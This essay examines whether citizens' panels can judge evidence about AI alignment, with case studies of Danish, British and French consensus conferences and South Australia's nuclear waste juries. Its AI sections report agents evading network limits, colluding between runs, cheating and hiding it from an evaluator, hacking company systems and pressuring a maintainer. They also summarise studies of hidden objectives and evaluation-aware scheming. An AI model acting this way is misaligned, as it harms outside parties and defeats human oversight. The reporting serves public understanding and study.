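# Citizens' assemblies and consensus conferences on the evidence about AI safety

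## Citizens' panels and the evidence about AI alignment

A mini-public is a small group of ordinary people, chosen to reflect a wider population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their findings. Organisers usually pick members by lot, a method called sortition, and adjust the draw so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) trace decision-making by randomly chosen citizens back to ancient Athens and report that the idea has gained ground again since the 2010s. Denmark's Board of Technology began putting technical questions to lay panels in the late 1980s. Since about 2019, some conveners (the bodies that commission and fund a mini-public and set its question) have asked panels about artificial intelligence.

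An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals that its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Alignment is unusually hard for outsiders to check. Companies and governments make claims about it that most people have neither the time nor the training to test. A mini-public might test some of these claims on everyone else's behalf. For this to succeed, the panel would have to judge the evidence well, and people who aren't on it would need a good reason to accept its judgement.

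### The main forms of mini-public

Most mini-publics follow the same pattern. The convener pays members for their time, and trained facilitators run the discussions. Witnesses, who may be experts, advocates or people affected by the issue, give evidence and answer members' questions. The group disbands after it reports. According to *Forms of Mini-publics* (Escobar and Elstub, 2017), a stewarding committee usually oversees the process and makes sure that members hear a balanced range of views. The committee has a good deal of power because it often draws up the list from which members choose their witnesses.

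Panels selected by lot are not fully random samples, because people choose whether to take part. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in a 2020 OECD study, describes the usual two-stage method, in which organisers post 10,000 to 20,000 letters to a random sample of the population, then draw a balanced group from the people who accept. Balancing the group by age or education cannot correct for every difference between people who accept and people who don't, such as prior interest in the subject.

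The table lists the four forms that matter most here. The ranges come from Escobar and Elstub, and the averages from Česnulaitytė, who used 289 cases that public authorities commissioned.

| Form | People | Days of meetings | Selection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 10–25 (average 16) | 7–8 (average 4.0) | Random, from volunteers | Joint report |
| Citizens' jury | 12–26 (average 34) | 2–5 (average 4.1) | Random | Joint recommendations or "verdict" |
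| Citizens' assembly | 100–160 (average 90) | 20–30 (average 18.8) | Random, from volunteers | Detailed recommendations, usually after a vote |
| Deliberative poll | 100–500 (average 226) | 2–3 (average 1.6) | Random | Survey of members' opinions, with no joint decision |

Some of the figures are inconsistent, partly because practitioners use the names loosely. Česnulaitytė reclassified five self-described citizens' assemblies as juries because they worked like juries, and many recent "assemblies" have only 40 or 50 members. For the consensus conference, the longer duration probably includes the weekends when members learn the subject before questioning experts in public.

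For judging evidence, the kind of output a panel produces matters more than its size. A deliberative poll measures how opinions shift after people have read briefings and heard experts. With a few hundred members, it can support statistical claims about what a better-informed public would think, but nobody has to explain the shift. Juries, consensus conferences and assemblies have to write down their reasons, so an outsider can check whether the panel understood what it heard. However, Escobar and Elstub point out that the smaller panels are diverse but do not aim to be statistically representative.

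### What alignment evidence consists of

The most familiar kind of alignment evidence is the evaluation, a test that puts an AI system in a set situation to see what it can do or tends to do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave a cybersecurity challenge to several AI agents, which are systems that carry out long series of actions with little human involvement. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people outside the exercise. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the agents' full capabilities, so the rate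 of about 8% should not be taken as a failure rate for AI products.

Researchers also study a model's internal workings, looking for patterns in its computations that correspond to particular concepts or aims. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI developer, tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, then asked four teams who did not know this to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective, using internal analysis, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. The result is encouraging for these methods, though the researchers had planted the objective and so knew there was something to find.

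Incident reports describe what has gone wrong in practice. The best-known example is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published in September 2026. It covers events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to its summary, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

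The panel used the Hugging Face case to distinguish misalignment from ordinary error. In passages that Common Dreams quotes, the panel explains that a system that answers wrongly out of ignorance will usually improve as it becomes more competent, but one whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions may get worse, because greater skill helps it pursue that goal. The panel classed the case as misalignment. It also listed ordinary security failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

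After the break-in, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed what had happened inside OpenAI's testing environment. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, they found that agents that were supposed to work alone had divided up labour and shared discoveries, that some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and that some agents had tried to interfere with their own scoring.

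A safety case combines such material into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind sketched one in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They argued, roughly, that a model must be able to evade monitoring and reason about its own circumstances to do serious harm by scheming against its overseers. Because the models they tested did poorly on 16 tests of these abilities, they concluded that those models almost certainly could not do serious harm in this way. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on knowing what a model's goals are, but it stops working once models acquire these abilities. The agents' conduct in the summer of 2026 suggests that it would be much harder to make now.

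### Why the evidence is hard to read

Developers produce most of this evidence. They own the models and hold the logs, and an outside auditor generally sees only what they agree to show. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the UN panel had warned in an earlier report about developers assessing their own systems, and had then relied heavily on developers' figures for its own claims about what AI can do. Outsiders without access have to guess. For example, one expert, Saxe, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the Hugging Face breach, but acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

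Even with the logs, a company may be unable to explain what its AI did. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company suspected a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but was uncertain.

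Tests can mislead because a model may behave differently when its situation looks like a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a model called o3 to follow rules against deception, and its rate of covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced misbehaviour. They could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. A layperson who saw only the two percentages would reasonably conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

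Specialists who accept the same facts can also disagree about how to interpret them. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes a split over the events of 2026. AI safety researchers have mostly seen a crisis of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to conceal their reasoning, while cybersecurity practitioners have mostly seen companies that neglected basic precautions. The essay partly agrees with both groups, arguing that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but that the problem of controlling more capable agents is still unsolved.

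Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the UN panel's framing altogether. They argue that the system did what its builders set it up to do, because harmful shortcuts follow when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules unenforced. They also object to treating the agents' written notes as a record of motives, since in their view such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. If they are right, the logs still prove that agents sent messages and broke into systems, but much of the material about agents "cheating" or making "sacrifices" is weak evidence of why they did so. The UN panel stated that it used such words only as shorthand for observable behaviour. The danger could still be serious, because an agent can do as much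 damage without a humanlike motive as with one.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, offered a useful way to sort these disputes at the launch of the brief. He distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from it, where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Scientists know that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems without human direction. They can only extrapolate what more capable agents would do, and views on that differ enormously. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) puts the chance of a takeover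 at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The UN panel declined to give any probability or date. It said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that stopping this incident does not assure control over more capable agents, and that uncertainty about severe outcomes is no assurance either.

Bengio's distinction leaves a gap for the cause of the incident. The cause is a fact about the past, so it is not extrapolation in the ordinary sense, but experts disagree about it nearly as much as about the future.

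### Three questions a panel may face

If a convener asks a citizens' jury whether a new AI system is aligned well enough to release, the jury has to answer three questions at once. A panel can be good at answering one and poor at answering another.

Questions about what the evidence shows include whether the tests resembled real use and whether a low rate of deception reflects the model's goals or its awareness of the test. These questions have right and wrong answers that don't depend on anyone's values, and a panel can get them wrong even by a vote of 15 to 3.

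Lay people rarely settle a technical dispute by working through the technical material themselves, so they need to judge which sources to trust. They can ask who paid a witness, what the witness was able to inspect, and whether independent experts agree. In 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of its own failures. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that staff first noticed the unauthorised activity in May and blocked it, but agents kept finding new ways out. Such candour counts in a company's favour. That autumn, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reproduces his statement that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Both facts bear on how much checking a safety report needs before anyone relies on it, though neither proves or disproves any particular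 claim in the report.

The remaining question is how much risk is acceptable, and for whose benefit. Experts can estimate the size of a risk, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether other people should bear it. Ordinary citizens have the strongest claim to be heard on this question. They may also reach a decision without settling the scientific dispute. Tucker and colleagues, for example, think corporate misbehaviour already justifies holding developers liable, whether or not anyone accepts the more catastrophic forecasts.

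Conveners and journalists can easily confuse these questions. If a jury recommends against release, its members may have found the tests unconvincing, distrusted the company, or accepted the company's figures and judged the remaining risk too high. A developer or regulator would have to respond differently to each of these reasons.

### Justified and perceived legitimacy

A panel can be legitimate in one of two senses without being legitimate in the other. Perceived legitimacy, which opinion surveys can measure, is people's belief that those entitled to make a decision made it in an acceptable way. Justified legitimacy depends on whether there are good reasons for that belief, such as a fair selection of members, balanced evidence and a competent reading of it. A panel that heard only a developer's own witnesses might win wide public confidence without deserving it. A careful panel would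 lack perceived legitimacy if nobody had heard of it.

Escobar and Elstub describe how a panel's findings might persuade people who were not there. A citizen without time to study an issue can reason that the recommendations come from "citizens like myself" and use them as a point of reference. The strength of this reasoning depends on the question the panel answered. If people with lives and values like mine have spent several weekends on a risk and decided it is worth taking, I have some reason to think I would have decided the same. Their likeness to me is much weaker evidence that they interpreted a technical test correctly, since anything that misled them would probably have misled me too. To judge their interpretation, I would want to know what evidence they saw, who chose it and whether anyone competent challenged it.

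The UN's expert panel has faced a similar demand. Tucker and colleagues noted that it named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations of its members' interests. They said this was not evidence of capture, but objected that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust. A citizens' panel would be open to the same objection if its convener kept its funding or its choice of witnesses private.

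## The Danish consensus conference

Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the consensus conference to an American method from 1977 for assessing medical technologies. A panel made up largely of experts read the literature, heard testimony from other experts and wrote a joint statement. Danish health researchers borrowed the method in the 1980s, partly to see whether it would work in a country without a long tradition of public hearings.

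From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a statutory body dating from 1986, gave the panel seats to lay people and made the experts witnesses. The panel's task also changed, from saying what the evidence showed about a medical treatment to saying whether, and on what conditions, society should accept a technology. This moved the emphasis from the evidence to acceptable risk, although lay members still had to form a view of the evidence.

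The method spread quickly. In *Between Consensus and Citizens*, Marris and Joly (1999) count 18 conferences in Denmark by the end of 1999 and at least 19 elsewhere. The Danish topics included air pollution, infertility, electronic identity cards and chemicals in food. Of the 19 conferences abroad, 12 dealt with genetic technologies.

### The procedure and who controls the evidence

The Board timed its conferences to the parliamentary calendar, starting work several months before parliament had to address an issue, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*. Whoever chooses the topic also words it, and the wording can limit what the panel is likely to conclude. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) describes the Board's 2003 conference on environmental economics, which includes putting money values on environmental damage. The Danish government had recently given this approach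 a larger role in its policy. The Board wanted to avoid a polarised debate, so it asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses, and its briefing material assumed that the method would become more influential. The panel could still reject the method, but Blok thinks the framing helps explain why it gave qualified approval instead.

A planning group of about six to eight professionals then takes over. It approves the briefing material, which a science journalist often writes, and chooses the speakers for the preparatory weekends. It also draws up the list of possible witnesses, as stewarding committees do in other mini-publics. This group has most of the power to shape the evidence, because lay members who are new to a subject are unlikely to ask for a witness they have never heard of. The Board's guidelines partly offset this by advising organisers to hold a hearing of interested parties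 beforehand.

Some organisers have advertised in the press for lay panel members, and others have written to people directly. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, gives typical figures of 2,000 invitations, 120 to 150 applicants (about 7% of those invited) and 14 members. The Board tried to screen out "hidden experts", meaning applicants with professional knowledge of the subject.

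The panel begins to have real influence at two preparatory weekends, where members learn about the subject. At the end of the second, they write the questions for the hearing and select their witnesses. *Consensus conference*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, counts this as a strength because members of citizens' juries and deliberative polls usually have less control over subject matter and witnesses. But a panel can also narrow the evidence by how it groups its questions. In 2003 the panel separated scientific questions from questions of ethics and culture. The economists mostly answered the first group and other experts the second, so the hearing was poorly set up to reveal the value judgements in the economists' calculations.

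The hearing takes place in front of journalists, interested parties and other members of the public. In the version that Health Canada describes in its guidance on public involvement, each expert speaks for half an hour on the first day and then takes questions. The panel then withdraws for discussion, and on the second day it cross-examines the experts to fill gaps in what it has heard. Asking the questions gives members considerable control over the discussion, but they depend on the experts for the answers. For example, the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* describes a panel that met in Copenhagen in September 1995 to consider, among other things, whether Denmark should allow the treatment. Experts told this panel, citing Danish practice, that nobody could patent a medical treatment. During a hearing, a lay member can check such a statement only by asking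 another expert who is in the room.

After the hearing, the panel has roughly 24 hours to write its report. It then reads the report to the experts, who may correct technical errors but may not change the recommendations. This safeguard is sensible but limited, because it catches wrong figures more easily than important omissions, and the line between error and judgement isn't always clear. If a panel writes that a risk is "highly uncertain", an expert may consider this a factual error even if the panel considers it a fair summary of the experts' disagreements.

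Finally, the organisers deliver the report to parliament and the press. Parliament has no duty to follow or even discuss it. In 2003 the parliamentary group on environmental policy did not take up the panel's statement. The Board's project coordinator told Blok that this lack of interest was unusual and disappointing.

### Gene technology in 1987 and food irradiation in 1989

The Board's first consensus conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Marris and Joly point out that the technology was then at an early stage, so many choices about its development were still open. Parliament decided afterwards not to fund gene technology on animals in a national research programme.

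Much of the agreement on regulating genetic engineering predated the lay panel, which limits how much can be credited to it. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported that by the summer of 1986 Denmark had passed an act prohibiting the release of genetically engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved it as a special case. In the April 1986 debate on the bill, a speaker for the Christian People's Party welcomed the strict framework, recalled that a very broad majority had asked for legislation, and noted that researchers and industry had themselves wanted guidelines in good time (Folketingstidende, the Danish parliamentary record, 1986). Pressure groups had also started a public debate on the subject before the Board took it up.

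The conference more plausibly influenced the funding decision, which came afterwards and concerned a specific programme on which parliament could still act. A committee report from the 1986–87 session, also in Folketingstidende, includes an amendment setting aside 3 million kroner for public information and technology assessment in 1987. The Board was to administer the money, apparently as part of the same research programme. If so, parliament had provided for the Board's advice before it knew what the advice would be. The panel may well have made the difference in the decision on animals, but parliament was already so cautious about gene technology that it might have reached the same decision without the panel.

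The Board and parliament's research committee organised the conference on food irradiation, which met in the parliament building from 22 to 24 May 1989. Irradiation exposes food to ionising radiation to kill microbes and pests. Parliament later adopted a policy against irradiation, except for dried spices, and Denmark kept to that policy in the following years.

A country can accept the scientific evidence on irradiation and still decide that it doesn't need irradiated food. An international conference in December 1988 had concluded that irradiation could reduce foodborne disease and losses after harvest, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1989), a publication of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In December 1989 a British health minister told parliament that expert bodies had found no evidence of a toxicological hazard at average doses up to 10 kilograys (Hansard, 1989). A country that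 accepts these findings may still prefer better hygiene, or doubt that inspectors could enforce the dose limits. The exception for spices suggests that Danish politicians weighed different uses separately and didn't regard irradiated food as poisonous in itself, though we can't determine their reasons from the policy alone.

The conference was also not the only cause of the ban. WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, reported in 1998 that Germany and Sweden also banned irradiation, and neither country appears in Marris and Joly's list of places that had held consensus conferences. The European Union's first list of permitted products, in the same year, covered only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings. Denmark's policy was therefore close to what some of its neighbours, and eventually the Union, reached by other routes. The panel probably gave Danish politicians a public justification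 and perhaps settled the matter sooner, which is a smaller effect than causing the ban.

The best general evidence on influence comes from *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998). Joss surveyed Danish members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them at length and reported a poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that lay participation helps elected institutions to assess technology but does not replace their own assessment, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate. Both cases fit this conclusion, because the conferences fed into debates that parties, pressure groups and committees were already having.

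### What changed in Britain and France

Britain held its first consensus conference in 1994, on plant biotechnology. The government did not initiate it, so the panel, unlike the Danish panels, had no clear connection to a pending decision. Campaign groups accused the organisers of belonging to the lobby for genetic modification and predicted that the panel would be unable to form its own opinion. The panel responded by sending every representative of the steering committee, including its own facilitator, out of the room while it wrote the report. The members evidently understood that outsiders would judge the report partly by who had been present. This kept the organisers out of the drafting, but they had already selected and framed the evidence.

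Purdue, a critic of the British conference, asked who decides which issues people may discuss, what counts as relevant knowledge, and whether anyone must pay attention to the result. He and others argued that the method strengthened scientists' authority, because it labelled everyone else "lay" and treated non-scientific objections as less serious. Levidow accused the organisers of trying to "technologize democracy" when they claimed to be democratising technology.

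France held a consensus conference in June 1998 on genetically modified organisms in farming and food. In November 1997 the government had announced, in the same press release, that it would let farmers grow a modified maize called Bt176 and that it would hold a public debate on modified crops, following the Danish model. Environmental and farmers' groups complained that the government was consulting people after it had made up its mind. Marris and Joly, who interviewed officials and other participants, found that senior civil servants saw the conference as a way out of a political and economic impasse. It also gave the government a respectable reason to delay further approvals while the European Commission and the United States were pressing for them.

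The government had a parliamentary office for science and technology (OPECST) organise the conference. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a member of parliament from the governing Socialist party, ran it alongside his own inquiry into the subject, in which he heard more than 200 people. His team had about six months to prepare, half the usual time.

The organisers mostly followed the Danish rules but made several changes that gave them more control. They feared that pressure groups would manipulate the panel, so they appointed a steering committee of seven researchers and invited no interested parties. They also dropped the preliminary hearing of those parties and had a marketing agency recruit the lay members. The steering committee told speakers at the preparatory weekends to cover themes taken from Le Déaut's private hearings, and the list of possible witnesses was drawn from people he had already heard.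 His inquiry therefore shaped the evidence at nearly every stage before the panel asked any questions.

Several environmental groups refused to take part. They objected that most of the organisers and teachers favoured biotechnology, and that no single set of teachers could be neutral, so the panel should hear conflicting accounts from the start. This objection is strong because the French organisers treated university and public-sector scientists as disinterested and postponed open disagreement until the final weekend, after the panel had learned the basic facts from one side.

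The panel heard 27 experts, including representatives of Monsanto and Novartis, and worked overnight for 20 hours to write its report. Observers summed up the report as "yes, but". The members did not oppose modified crops in principle, but they asked for reliable labelling, separate supply chains, legal liability for later harm, more public research on ecological risks, and seats for representatives of society in the regulatory system. They also wanted developers to stop using antibiotic resistance genes as markers when modifying plants. Some members favoured a moratorium until these conditions were met.

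Le Déaut finished his own report within about a week, and it agreed with most of the panel's recommendations. In late July the government authorised two more kinds of maize, imposed a two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape that can cross with wild plants, and promised better labelling. These positions were essentially the same as the previous November's, and the government never answered the panel's report directly. Civil servants told Marris and Joly that the panel had backed them up. Marris and Joly broadly accept this, and conclude that the conference added legitimacy to a new policy that some people in the government still resisted.

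The conference did much less for legitimacy among the public. In focus groups, Marris and Joly found that people were essentially unaware of it. The football World Cup, held in France that month, contributed to this. People tended to like the idea when they heard about it, but they took the fact that they hadn't heard of it before as a sign that the authorities had not really wanted a debate.

Comparative studies suggest that bad organisation does not fully explain the French experience. In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States and found that the same method had very different potential in different political systems. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the French conference with a Swiss one on electricity and concludes that the democratic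 content of such an event depends heavily on how the organisers frame the issue at the start. A government could therefore follow the Danish procedure exactly for a citizens' panel on AI and still get a very different result.

### How well lay panels handled technical material

Lay panels have generally impressed observers. Before the French conference, the organisers and their opponents expected the members to be easy to manipulate. Marris and Joly report that the members instead interrupted their teachers and the experts and made them return to points the panel thought important. One newspaper called the members discourteous in a headline. The panel also noticed a gap between the biotechnology companies' publicity and reality, and did not take up the argument that modified crops were needed to feed poor countries. In Marris and Joly's view, the experts and politicians learned more from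 the process than the citizens did.

The panel's demand about antibiotic resistance genes shows the limits of this competence. Le Déaut, a biochemist, thought regulators should distinguish between two types of marker gene, because bacteria that picked them up could use one type more easily than the other. He wanted to ban only the riskier type and assess the other case by case. The panel rejected both types. Marris and Joly found that nobody else in France had raised the distinction in public or expert debate, so the panel had hardly failed to follow the evidence. The government considered the risk minor compared with the overuse of antibiotics in medicine and animal feed. A panel can question its witnesses energetically and still miss a technical point that none of them mentions. In the same way, a panel on AI could miss that a model had suspected it was being tested if no witness mentioned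 it.

Blok studied how lay people at the 2003 conference dealt with experts who disagreed in front of them. Of the 19 witnesses, nine were trained as economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists and an environmental sociologist. One of the main disputes was over the discount rate, which determines how much less a future cost or benefit counts than a present one. At a high rate, damage a century from now counts for almost nothing. The sociologist proposed a rate of zero, which would have undermined the economists' whole way of calculating. In responding, the economists revealed that they disagreed with each other about the right rate.

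In its statement, the panel recorded the disagreement, asked that analyses always state their uncertainties publicly, and recommended that experts from other disciplines help to design and check the economists' work. It called the method useful under certain conditions but insisted that politicians remain responsible for ethical choices. The members worried that someone could manipulate results by choosing a convenient rate, so they asked for an agreed standard. This was a competent response to a technical dispute they couldn't settle themselves, because they worked out which assumption mattered, saw that it was partly a value judgement, and proposed ways to stop specialists from hiding it.

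The panel's judgement of the witnesses as people is harder to assess. According to the project coordinator, members lost some respect for the economists because the economists did not listen to their concerns. Some of the economists complained that the citizens would not listen either. Blok argues that the panel reasonably took the economists' inability to reflect on their own values as a sign of unreliability. That may be so, but an arrogant expert can still be right. Blok also observes that lay people tend to weigh a witness's institution, communication skills and general manner along with the arguments, and he says the sociologist used the drama of the hearing most effectively. Her performance exposed a real weakness in the economists' position, but a persuasive witness with a bad argument might have used the same skills to mislead the panel.

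These findings also rest on limited evidence. Marris and Joly note that most earlier studies of consensus conferences came from people who had helped organise or promote them. In France, OPECST refused to set up an official evaluation. Blok attended the Danish hearing, read the documents and interviewed the coordinator, but nobody recorded the panel's private discussions. None of these researchers checked a panel's factual statements one by one, as evaluators later did in Oregon. Their studies provide good evidence that lay people can ask sharp questions and recognise an important dispute, but weaker evidence that the panels wrote accurate reports.

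### Whether the search for consensus hides disagreement

Critics have long worried that a panel under pressure to agree will hide its disagreements. The Board's own guidelines give this worry some support, since they instruct the panel to seek "the widest consensus" and to include minority opinions only if the discussion reveals very wide differences. Under this rule, a panel split nine to five might publish a text that everyone could tolerate, and readers would never learn of the split. The time limit adds to the pressure, because tired people finishing a report overnight have a strong incentive to settle for vague wording.

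The French organisers disliked the idea of consensus so much that they called their event a "citizens' conference", but the panel's facilitator said its members received practically the same instructions as a Danish panel. The members still wrote in their report that only some of them wanted a moratorium, so panels can express dissent under the consensus rule. Marris and Joly say such statements are unusual for a consensus conference, and they suspect that the panel made this one because several witnesses had urged a moratorium.

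Defenders of the method reply that members are supposed to reach consensus by deliberating towards a shared understanding, not by majority vote or bargaining, as Perko (2025) explains in *The Danish consensus conference*. Health Canada adds that the panel's verdict need not be completely unanimous. But outsiders who see only the final text can't tell deliberation from bargaining. Blok, who is sympathetic to the method, acknowledges that the 2003 statement was most probably a product of negotiation and compromise.

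Blok defends these events by suggesting that they could also be called "expert dissent conferences", because their main value is in exposing disagreements among experts, so that citizens can question assumptions that specialists usually leave unstated. The 2003 panel's report did this for the discount rate. This is a good argument for the hearing, but it only partly answers the objection, which is about disagreement among the panel members. A report could describe the experts' disputes well and still hide that the members were divided about which experts to believe.

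Panels may typically reach a "yes, but" verdict because conditions such as labelling and public oversight are the easiest things for a divided group to agree on. Marris and Joly think instead that people really do care most about the institutions that control a technology, and they cite supporting research on public attitudes to risk. Both explanations could be true. The simplest remedy for this ambiguity would be to publish how many members supported each finding, and to separate findings about the evidence from findings about acceptable risk. It would be useful to know that nearly all members found a safety test unconvincing, even if they were evenly divided on whether to allow the product.

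### The Board after 2012

In 2012 Denmark abolished the act that governed the Board, and the organisation continued as a private foundation. EPTA's *Denmark*, a profile by the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, says the organisation was previously a full member of the network but has been only an associated member since 2017. In 2023 it merged with DeltagerDanmark, which works with Danish municipalities on public participation in the green transition. The merged organisation had a staff of 65, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations*, and took the name Democracy X in 2024.

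Democracy X still specialises in involving the public in technology assessment, and its projects often engage Danish members of parliament. EPTA's profile of the organisation lists "technological acceleration", planetary boundaries and the need for democratic innovation among its main concerns. AI would fit under the first, but the profile mentions no citizens' panel on AI, and it is unclear whether the Board or its successor has ever held a consensus conference on the subject. If Democracy X convened one now, the report would reach parliament as advice from a private foundation, without the statutory standing the Board had in 1987 and 1989.

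## South Australia's nuclear waste juries

In 2016 the government of South Australia asked two citizens' juries to advise it on whether the state should store and bury other countries' nuclear waste for a fee. A Royal Commission, the most formal kind of public inquiry in Australia, had just recommended that the government pursue the idea. The second jury had more than 300 members, far more than any Danish panel, and about two-thirds of them rejected the idea outright. The financial argument for it depended on one commissioned study, and two of the study's authors led an association that promotes such projects.

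### The Royal Commission and the two juries

The state government set up the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission in March 2015 to investigate whether South Australia should expand its role in the nuclear industry. Kevin Scarce, a retired rear admiral and former governor of the state, led it. In its final report, in May 2016, the commission recommended pursuing facilities for used reactor fuel and intermediate-level waste from abroad. The industry's international association welcomed the recommendation, according to World Nuclear News' *Australian Royal Commission delivers final report*.

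The commission recommended that the government define the project in broad terms, find out whether there was "social consent to proceed", and ask possible client countries whether they would commit to it. It did not propose to start building. Nuclear Economics Consulting Group's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report Commercial Model* (2016) reprints the recommendations.

The juries were part of the search for consent. The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that designs citizens' juries, oversaw them, and the company DemocracyCo ran the sessions. In *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, Carson (2017), the foundation's research director, reports that newDemocracy was initially advised that the government had two problems, that nobody would read the commission's report and that citizens did not trust public agencies to handle their views neutrally.

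The first jury's 52 randomly selected members read the commission's report and identified the matters that the whole state would want to discuss. The jury met in July 2016 and chose the waste facility as the most significant of these, according to the government's account in Parliament of South Australia (2016). Echo Education reports that officials then held informal meetings at more than 100 sites.

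Carson counts 328 people on the second jury, including some from the first, although news reports usually gave the figure as 350. They met for six days over three weekends in October and November. They were asked "under what circumstances, if any," South Australia could "pursue the opportunity to store and dispose of nuclear waste from other countries", according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. The words "if any" allowed the jury to refuse, but "opportunity" was the word supporters of the project would have used.

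Organisers matched the jurors to the state's population by demographics, not by their opinions on nuclear waste. Carson estimates that about 5% of jurors had strong views on the subject, much as in the wider community. But she believes only four members of the second jury were Indigenous, compared with three of the 52 on the first.

### The economic model and the evidence on safety

Jacobs, an engineering company with a nuclear business, and MCM, a smaller consultancy, prepared the financial study for the commission. They projected revenue of A$257 billion, costs of A$145 billion, and a net benefit of A$51 billion, according to RenewEconomy's *SA nuclear waste dump proposal should be "laughed out of town"*. The net benefit is much smaller than revenue minus costs because it discounts income from far in the future. The Australia Institute, a think tank, reviewed the figures and thought they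 were optimistic.

Most of the projected revenue in the consultants' main scenario depended on two assumptions: that the state would take 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, and that it would charge $1.75 million per tonne, for a total of about $242 billion. There was no market price because no multinational repository existed, so the consultants estimated how much a country would pay to avoid building its own, then subtracted the cost of packing the waste and shipping it to Australia.

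Critics challenged the price months before the second jury met. InDaily's *How a high-level nuclear waste dump could lose money* (2016) compared that price with construction costs of roughly $1.13 million a tonne in Sweden and $0.65 million in Finland. The project would lose money, according to the article, if South Australia could charge only these amounts and attracted a quarter of the world's high-level waste.

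Nuclear Economics Consulting Group, an American firm, later reviewed the model for a committee of the state parliament. It calculated the profit margin at the high, baseline and low prices in the original consultants' scenarios. The table gives its results in millions of Australian dollars per tonne. The royalties are payments into a proposed state wealth fund.

| Price | Cost before royalties | Margin before royalties | Margin after royalties |
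|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 (high) | 1.053 | 1.447 | 1.054 |
| 1.75 (baseline) | 1.053 | 0.697 | 0.417 |
| 1.00 (low) | 1.053 | −0.053 | −0.220 |

At the baseline price, a cost overrun of about 30% would have eliminated the margin after royalties. The reviewers called the estimates of what clients would pay "overly general and optimistic". The underlying cost figures came from different countries and periods, and some of those countries were not potential clients. Countries could often store spent fuel safely and cheaply at their power stations for decades, so they might not be in a hurry to pay South Australia. However, the model also left out the jobs and tax revenue that the project would bring to the state.

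Spent fuel remains hazardous for many thousands of years, so nobody can test a repository for as long as it has to last. To judge its safety, engineers have to rely on geology and on predictions of how the containers will behave. The reviewers noted that deep burial appears to be the solution in some or even most countries, but that there were few successful repositories to learn from. They also pointed out that Australia's radiation regulator had never overseen a project of this type or scale.

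The jury began with too little of this material. Carson recalls that the opening presentation on the first day explained how the commission had worked, because activists had attacked its integrity. Members needed to hear what the state would build, which was a stadium-sized concrete bunker several hundred metres underground, and how much radiation would reach the surface. As a result, they knew less than the organisers had expected when they questioned later witnesses.

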